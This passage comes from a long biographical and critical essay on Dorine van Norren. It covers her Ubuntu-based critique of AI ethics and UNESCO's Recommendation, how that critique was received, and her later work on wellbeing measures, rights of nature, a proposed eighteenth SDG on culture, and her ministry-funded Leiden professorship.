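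The working paper proposes no tax, ownership rule or licence that would spread the gains. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who helped draft UNESCO's text, describes the problem more concretely in the Rathenau Instituut interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*. She says West Africans label traffic images for makers of self-driving cars, in terrible conditions and for almost no pay, and will never have access to the technology they are helping to build.

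On privacy, the conference version said only that Ubuntu prefers openness within the group to individual privacy. The published abstract adds that Ubuntu also calls for stronger protection of group privacy. This addition is important because a person who hands over a genetic profile or a list of contacts also reveals things about relatives and friends who have not agreed to it, a problem that individual consent does not solve. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), which is sceptical of most writing on Ubuntu and AI, singles out privacy as a field in which the philosophy does change the analysis, because it leads to shared oversight of data instead of separate permissions. However, protecting a group from a technology company does not help a member who wants to keep an illness private from the group.

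Her argument about care robots is the most original in the paper. She describes care as an exchange of Ntu. When a grandson washes and feeds his grandmother, she receives company as well as help, and he draws on her experience and becomes a fuller moral person by looking after her. Even if a robot did the work perfectly, both of them would lose something. Van Norren also fears that robots brought in as a supplement will gradually replace people because they are cheaper. She does not reject AI in care altogether, since it could help families and neighbours look after people at home.

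Readers can see the point about the grandson without believing in Ntu, but most discussions of care robots miss it because they look only at the patient. However, the old woman may have no grandson nearby, and without the robot she may have nobody to care for her. Enriching care is also work, and it often falls to a daughter or daughter-in-law. Afrika Techno Policy commends Mensah and van Wynsberghe for raising this kind of question in 2025, when they used African feminism to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu.

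### What gets lost in translation

Van Norren finds the meaning of Ubuntu in the grammar of the Nguni languages, which include isiZulu and isiXhosa. She describes *ubu*, abstract being, as meeting *ntu* in an endless cycle of creation and destruction. She calls English noun-based and directed at results, and African languages verb-based and directed at processes. Programmers will mostly work in English, and computers need formal languages, which remove ambiguity and metaphor. Some meaning is therefore lost in translation into English, and more in translation into code. She expects Dutch to lose less than African languages do.

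Much of this comes from the COMEST study, in which the commission warned that translation into formal languages is never neutral. Van Norren added the contrast between nouns and verbs, which is too sweeping for Africa's some two thousand languages. *Ubuntu* is itself a noun, and it comes from the Nguni languages, which are known for their elaborate noun classes.

The technical part is also out of date. A language model learns patterns from large quantities of text and does not convert an isiZulu sentence into logical formulas before answering. The language its programmers wrote the code in has little effect on what it learns. The more serious problem is that far less text exists in isiZulu than in English. Testing her claim properly would mean giving models the same tasks in isiZulu or isiXhosa and in English, then checking whether they failed on the concepts she has in mind or made more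 mistakes in general.

Research on how language models portray Africans gives van Norren some indirect support. *Insidious by Design* (2026) finds that the models write fluently but express the personhood of African characters mainly through sacrifice for the family and duty to the community. It calls this an individualist's view of African life, which leads to criticism or exoticism and never to understanding. If so, models can lose meaning even when they write grammatically. The finding is also awkward for van Norren, because she writes in her own summary of Ubuntu that people develop personhood by fulfilling their role in the community and that having children is a core duty.

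### Whether African philosophers had a say

The conference abstract included the question of whether African philosophers were taking part in UNESCO's discussions, or "simply AI experts from Africa". At least one philosopher took part. Ruttkamp-Bloem, who heads the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria, belonged to the expert group and chaired the bureau that oversaw the final drafting. Yilma counts six Africans among the 24 experts. Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that African participation in such bodies is often token, but that "that is really not the case here".

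Ubuntu also influenced the text. According to Ruttkamp-Bloem, the experts added a value first called "living in harmony", which combined Ubuntu with Latin American and Asian ideas about coexistence with nature. In the adopted Recommendation it became "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Yilma confirms that the passage reflects Ubuntu, though it does not use the word. The combination closely resembles the one in van Norren's thesis, but nothing connects it with her.

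Her worry therefore proved largely unfounded, and the evidence was available months before the conference, when the experts finished their first draft. In the 2022 article she nevertheless repeats that UNESCO's consultation did not automatically reach African philosophers or sages, "as many are educated in Western(ized) education systems". Almost any professor could fail that test, and UNESCO can do little with a complaint that no appointment can satisfy. The complaint is stronger for sages, because a group of appointed experts is unlikely to include a village elder.

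Yilma objects that the Recommendation states that people are interconnected without putting the idea in context. He also examined the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda and found ideas resembling Ubuntu only in Benin's, which does not use the term. As with the SDGs, African governments have shown less interest in Ubuntu than its advocates have.

### Reception

Frank-Siegel (2022) summarised the working paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute before the article appeared. In the summary, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Ubuntu*, he calls the paper "an interesting way forward". He accepts van Norren's view that machines lack Ntu but is more open than she is to AI as a tool for working out a new morality. He also asks whether regional rules might be better than a global system.

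Yilma is the most thorough sceptic. In his view, Ubuntu is too vague to guide a developer, has meant different things at different times, and does not represent a continent of 55 countries. He cites van Norren's article when noting that an early version of South Africa's current constitution included Ubuntu but the final one did not. He does not name her among the scholars who present Ubuntu as a remedy for Western AI ethics. However, he undermines her wider work by citing Christian Gade's research, which found that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, her main example of restorative justice, made no conscious attempt to use Ubuntu.

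In October 2025 Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh of the University of Cape Town gave a seminar on how debates about AI often reduce Africa's contribution to a single idea. In the abstract, *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, Nyamnjoh warns that invoking Ubuntu uncritically "risks tokenism". The abstract does not name van Norren or any other author, and Afrika Techno Policy does not single her out when it complains that writers assert the promise of Ubuntu but go no further.

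Parts of her paper still fit the description. She calls Ubuntu "the root of all African philosophy", which is the kind of reduction Nyamnjoh has in mind. Several entries in her table, such as "explainability towards the group", do little more than add the group to a principle COMEST already had. The criticism doesn't apply to the passages on care and group privacy, where Ubuntu leads to a different conclusion about what a robot takes away or whose consent matters.

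Later authors have tried to turn Ubuntu into practical instructions. Amugongo and colleagues find existing treatments of Ubuntu and trust in AI "somewhat superficial". They want developers to work with communities over the long term and to record whom they consulted and how those people's values entered the system. An auditor could check such a record, but could not check most of the Ubuntu column in van Norren's table.

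## Public advocacy, four books and a Leiden professorship, 2018 to 2026

After four years of UNESCO work, van Norren returned to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2020 as strategic adviser for the Western Hemisphere, the post she still holds. Van Norren (2025) writes in *Asian Gross National Happiness and its View on Law, Human Rights* that her research did not lead to the ambassadorship she had hoped for. She tried to teach her colleagues some of what she had learned, and several departments, including those for Africa and the SDGs, held round tables with her.

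She continued her research alongside this job. Leiden's Van Vollenhoven Institute for Law, Governance and Society made her an associate researcher after her doctorate, and the philosophy department of the University of Pretoria did the same in 2023. She also wrote for a wider Dutch public, mainly about measures of wellbeing and legal rights for nature.

### Wellbeing beyond national income

In May 2019 the Dutch statistics office was about to publish its second monitor of "broader wellbeing", which measures more than national income. In *Broader wellbeing*, an article for a diplomats' magazine, Van Norren traces the monitor to a parliamentary commission. She writes that the commission drew on the work of Stiglitz and Sen, but above all on Bhutan, where the GreenLeft party got the idea for its 2010 call to measure Gross National Happiness.

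The monitor covers the Netherlands today, the resources left for later generations, and Dutch use of resources abroad. Van Norren likens the second part to the Ubuntu idea that the unborn already belong to the community. The two ideas are similar, but the UN's standard definition of sustainable development already includes protecting future generations, so the similarity is not evidence of African influence.

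She also had to explain why Bhutan, the country of happiness, ranked only 97th of 156 in the 2018 World Happiness Report. A Japanese researcher had told her that a Buddhist may consider 5 out of 10 ideal because it is the point of balance, while a Westerner would consider it a poor mark. She does not mention any test of this explanation, such as checking whether answers in Buddhist countries cluster around the middle of the scale.

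Karma Ura, who directs the institute behind Bhutan's own index, explains its method in his foreword to van Norren's book on the country. The index uses 33 indicators rather than a single mark, and each indicator has a threshold that a person either meets or does not. Anything above the threshold adds nothing, so a rich household's third car raises national income but not the index. Officials can also break the result down by village, sex or income to see who lacks what. Ura acknowledges that the index is partly an ethical judgement, because somebody has to decide how much is enough.

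Some results have been unfavourable to the government. Van Norren and Seehawer report that community vitality, cultural vibrancy and spirituality declined between the 2010 and 2022 surveys. This is a good argument for the index, because national income would not have shown the decline.

### Rights for rivers, mountains and a plantation

In June 2021 the newspaper *Trouw* published van Norren's call to put rights of nature in the Dutch constitution, according to Leiden University's list of her publications. On 22 April 2022, International Mother Earth Day, *NRC* published her argument that European mountains and rivers should have rights too. That November, in *de Volkskrant*, she and Wilma Nijland proposed giving such rights to Plantage Bolivia, an old plantation on the Dutch Caribbean island of Bonaire, as a way to counter climate change.

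Others had started the Dutch debate. Milieumagazine's *Natuur nog steeds vrijwel vogelvrij* (2021) reports that Jan van de Venis, Tineke Lambooy and Arjan Berkhuysen argued in *Trouw* in 2018 for giving rights to the Wadden Sea, the tidal sea along the north coast. Van Norren contributed her knowledge of how such rights had worked in Ecuador.

In October 2022, van Norren explained to Dutch readers in *Rechten voor de Natuur* that a right to a clean environment belongs to people, so it offers little help when damage does not directly affect them. Ecuador's constitution instead gives nature itself a right to respect for its cycles, to restoration after damage and to protection of species at risk of extinction (van Norren, 2022). Any citizen may go to court on nature's behalf.

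Two cases show the difference that rights of nature can make. People living along the Vilcabamba river first used ordinary environmental law against a municipality whose road-building had affected the river. They won in 2011 only when they relied on the river's own rights, and the municipality then failed to carry out the judgment for years. In the Galápagos, fishermen accused of catching sharks illegally used to claim that they had caught them outside Ecuadorian waters, and nobody could prove otherwise. That defence stopped working once the sharks' protection rested on the rights of nature.

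Early rights-of-nature cases succeeded against a shrimp fisherman, a pig farmer and small-scale miners, whose tools the government destroyed, but failed against Mirador, a large mine. Van Norren attributes the defeats to political pressure on judges, and reports that campaigners stopped bringing cases against large mines and oil projects for fear of setting bad precedents. Judges ruled against mining concessions in places such as the Los Cedros forest only after the courts had regained their independence. A new right of this kind can therefore fall hardest on people without lawyers, at least at first, a point van Norren does not develop.

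Conservatives in Ecuador objected that nature has no reason or moral capacity and so cannot be represented in court. Van Norren reports that the reply that won over the sceptics was that a company is also an abstract entity, and people represent it. She adds that courts already weigh competing interests, and asks why they should not weigh nature's too.

This refutes the claim that only a reasoning being can hold rights, but leaves open who may speak for a river. A company's directors can instruct its lawyer, whereas two citizens can go to court for the same river, one to have an old dam removed and the other to keep it and protect the birds on the lake behind it. Van Norren accepts that courts would still have to decide what counts as "natural" and how to weigh competing interests, and she suggests Ecuador's case law as a guide.

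A Dutch constitutional right of nature would also be weaker than Ecuador's. The constitution already obliges the government to protect the environment, but Dutch judges may not test acts of parliament against the constitution. *Proeve van een Grondwetsherziening*, written by 23 contributors, most of them young legal scholars, has to assume this ban is lifted to consider what stronger social rights might achieve. While the ban stands, a right of nature could help challenge a municipality's decision but not a statute that permitted environmental damage.

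An ordinary law for one area might therefore do more. Van Norren describes the Spanish example of Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon that became the first natural area in Europe with legal rights. After masses of dead fish washed ashore, residents and a university proposed the law, and even some local polluters joined them. Campaigners collected signatures to bypass an unwilling regional government and take the bill to the national parliament. Van Norren expected a board of interest groups to settle disputes by negotiation rather than lawsuits, though the law as adopted also lets anyone go to court on the lagoon's behalf. She notes as a drawback that the law does nothing for nature elsewhere.

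Van Norren wrote her 2019 article on wellbeing "on a personal title", with a note that it did not reflect the opinion of either ministry she worked for. Her publisher uses the same phrase about *Development as Service*. The October 2022 article has no such note, and its byline lists her ministry post first. The article does not present rights of nature as Dutch policy, but she comments on Ecuador's government and courts while advising her own government on the region, so a disclaimer would have been useful.

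### Four books from one thesis

In 2025 Cambridge Scholars Publishing, a company in Newcastle upon Tyne with no connection to Cambridge University Press, published van Norren's updated thesis as four books. Three expand the country studies, two of which had been annexes to the thesis, and the fourth makes the comparison:

- *African Ubuntu* covers South African law from family disputes to contracts, the "people first" rules for officials, and diplomacy.
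- *Latin American Buen Vivir and Rights of Nature* has more than a hundred pages on court cases and follows Ecuador's policy plans up to 2025.
- *Asian Gross National Happiness* compares Bhutan's surveys of 2010, 2015 and 2022. It also reproduces the questionnaire with which officials scored new policies, and shows how they applied such screening to joining the World Trade Organization.
- *Development as Service* contains the development theory, the history of both sets of UN goals, the similarities and differences between the three philosophies, and the Wheel of Values.

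Each country volume covers the philosophy, its merits, the criticisms, and then its use in law, policy and the SDG talks. This shared order makes the volumes easy to consult. The chapters on criticism address awkward subjects. In the Bhutan volume, these include the position of the Hindu minority, freedom of religion and the independence of the media.

Albie Sachs, the former South African judge, lost an arm and the sight of one eye to a bomb that apartheid agents had put in his car. In his foreword to van Norren (2025), *African Ubuntu and its View on Law, Human Rights and Sustainable Development Goals*, he recalls meeting the attack's organiser through the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. He cared more about the man discovering his humanity than about him going to jail. It is a moving case for restorative justice, but Sachs chose to be generous, and a court cannot demand the same of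 every victim.

Van Norren's prefaces do not quite agree. The AIV's "fierce rebuttal" of her proposal becomes a "lukewarm" reception in her volume on Buen Vivir. In the Ubuntu volume, she writes that the chairperson suggested she do the research herself. There she also dates the Guguletu conversation to a later visit rather than to her student months in 1994. She explains her seat at Mandela's inauguration more plainly too, saying she had come to sing with a university choir and slipped into the hall with two friends. Such differences are natural after so many years, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single version.

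The endorsements on the publisher's page for *Development as Service* come from Kamau, who wrote its foreword, and from van Norren's two thesis supervisors. All three know the work well but are not independent reviewers.

### A fourth worldview and an eighteenth goal

In October 2024 van Norren spoke about Ubuntu in The Hague at an event co-organised by the Netherlands Institute for Multiparty Democracy (NIMD). NIMD's *#DemocracyDrinks on Ubuntu* (2024) reports that she credited the SDGs with significant progress but wanted a framework based on relationships instead of goals. The following year she and Maren Seehawer, of the Norwegian School of Theology, Religion and Society, examined what such a framework might mean after 2030.

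Van Norren and Seehawer began with "Two-Eyed Seeing", a method promoted by Mi'kmaw elders in North America. A person learns to see with the strengths of indigenous knowledge through one eye and those of Western knowledge through the other, and to use both. Critics complain that institutions have turned this into a feel-good exercise that leaves Western knowledge dominant. They therefore propose "Multiple-Eyed Seeing", in which the Western eye is only one of many and each tradition can be used to challenge the others.

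The new eye is that of the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. *Arbediehtu*, their traditional knowledge, includes the idea of a "round life" in which people, animals and land depend on one another. With the Sámi case, the argument also applies to rich European states that regard themselves as environmental leaders. Hydropower, wind farms and mines for the green transition take up land that Sámi herders need for their reindeer, which some critics call "green colonialism".

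This is a valuable addition, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the other three worldviews. The article uses no new interviews, and it takes the charge of green colonialism from a bachelor's thesis. Van Norren and Seehawer found no study of Sámi views on the individual SDGs, so they assume that Sámi views are close to those of Buen Vivir. They should not infer one people's views from another's, because their method is meant to give each people its own perspective.

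They derive "Harmony with Nature" from the four worldviews as the overall aim, in place of sustainable development. In practice, they propose the more modest step of keeping the 17 goals and adding an eighteenth on culture. These are five of the nine areas in the new goal.

| Area | Principle | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Nature has value in itself and belongs to the community | Progress of rights of nature |
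| Economy | The economy serves collective wellbeing | Community as well as individual wellbeing; legal room for shared resources |
| Health | Physical, mental, spiritual and communal health are connected | Balanced use of time; effects of spiritual practices and alternative medicine |
| Gender | Masculine, feminine and community values are in balance | The economics of care; respect for community values |
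| Government | Restorative justice exists beside punishment, and leaders consider many generations | Restorative practices; room for leadership that looks seven generations back and ahead |

Some of this is workable. Bhutan already measures how people use their time, and counting unpaid care would include much of the work that national income leaves out. It is harder to see how to measure room for seven-generation leadership. The gender row is the most worrying, because respect for community values could count as progress even where those values keep women at home. Van Norren and Seehawer intend their principles to complement individual rights. But according to NIMD, van Norren explained in the 2024 talk that Ubuntu puts communal rights above individual rights that harm the community. Applying that rule requires someone to decide when an individual right does such harm.

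The proposal also seems inconsistent with the rest of the article, which describes goals and indicators as a Western management technique. The reason is probably diplomatic, since governments are more likely to add a goal than to abandon the system. Van Norren and Seehawer acknowledge the obstacles, noting that rich countries resisted the non-binding UN declaration on indigenous peoples for more than twenty years. They suspect that the world lacks the willingness to give up material privileges more than it lacks knowledge, and a culture goal would not create that willingness.

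The article mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, as one of the developments that complicate the task. Leiden University's profile of van Norren includes an undated video lecture on AI and Ubuntu, but no statement on AI clearly from 2023 or later.

### The Leiden chair

On 1 June 2026 van Norren took up a special professorship in "Intercultural Rights, Citizenship, and Sustainability" at Leiden University College The Hague. The appointment is for five years at 0.2 of a full-time post. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs established and funds the chair.

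Giles Scott-Smith, the college's dean, expects the chair to be a "bridge" between the academic world and the ministry and to create new opportunities for students. Marije Balt, the ministry's knowledge envoy, wants research and policy questions to inform each other. Van Norren says the ministry seeks equal partnerships with countries in the Global South, and that its staff must learn to listen better.

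Her example comes from the Ecuadorian Amazon, where she read the SDGs aloud to members of the Achuar people. They did not consider themselves poor, and the forest gave them enough food. On health, they replied that Western companies came to steal their medical knowledge. When she reached clean water, they grew angry and asked whether she planned to privatise their water and sell it back to them. She protested that she was only researching the goals, which were not hers, but the conversation was over. The story shows how well-meant goals can sound to people who had no part in writing them, though one community cannot speak for all of Ecuador's poor, many of whom may want what the goals promise.

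The funding lets the ministry help decide which subjects have a professor, and the professor is also its employee. Outside money is normal for a special chair, and there is no sign that the ministry has tried to influence her conclusions. It earlier sponsored a thesis that criticised goals its own diplomats had helped to negotiate. But that criticism concerned UN texts and Western assumptions in general, and any official would find it harder to criticise her own minister's current policy. Van Norren points out in the 2022 article that countries such as Ecuador suffer heavy ecological damage to supply raw materials for sustainable energy. A study of the Dutch share in that demand would test her freedom to criticise ministry policy, and would concern both her professorship and her ministry job.
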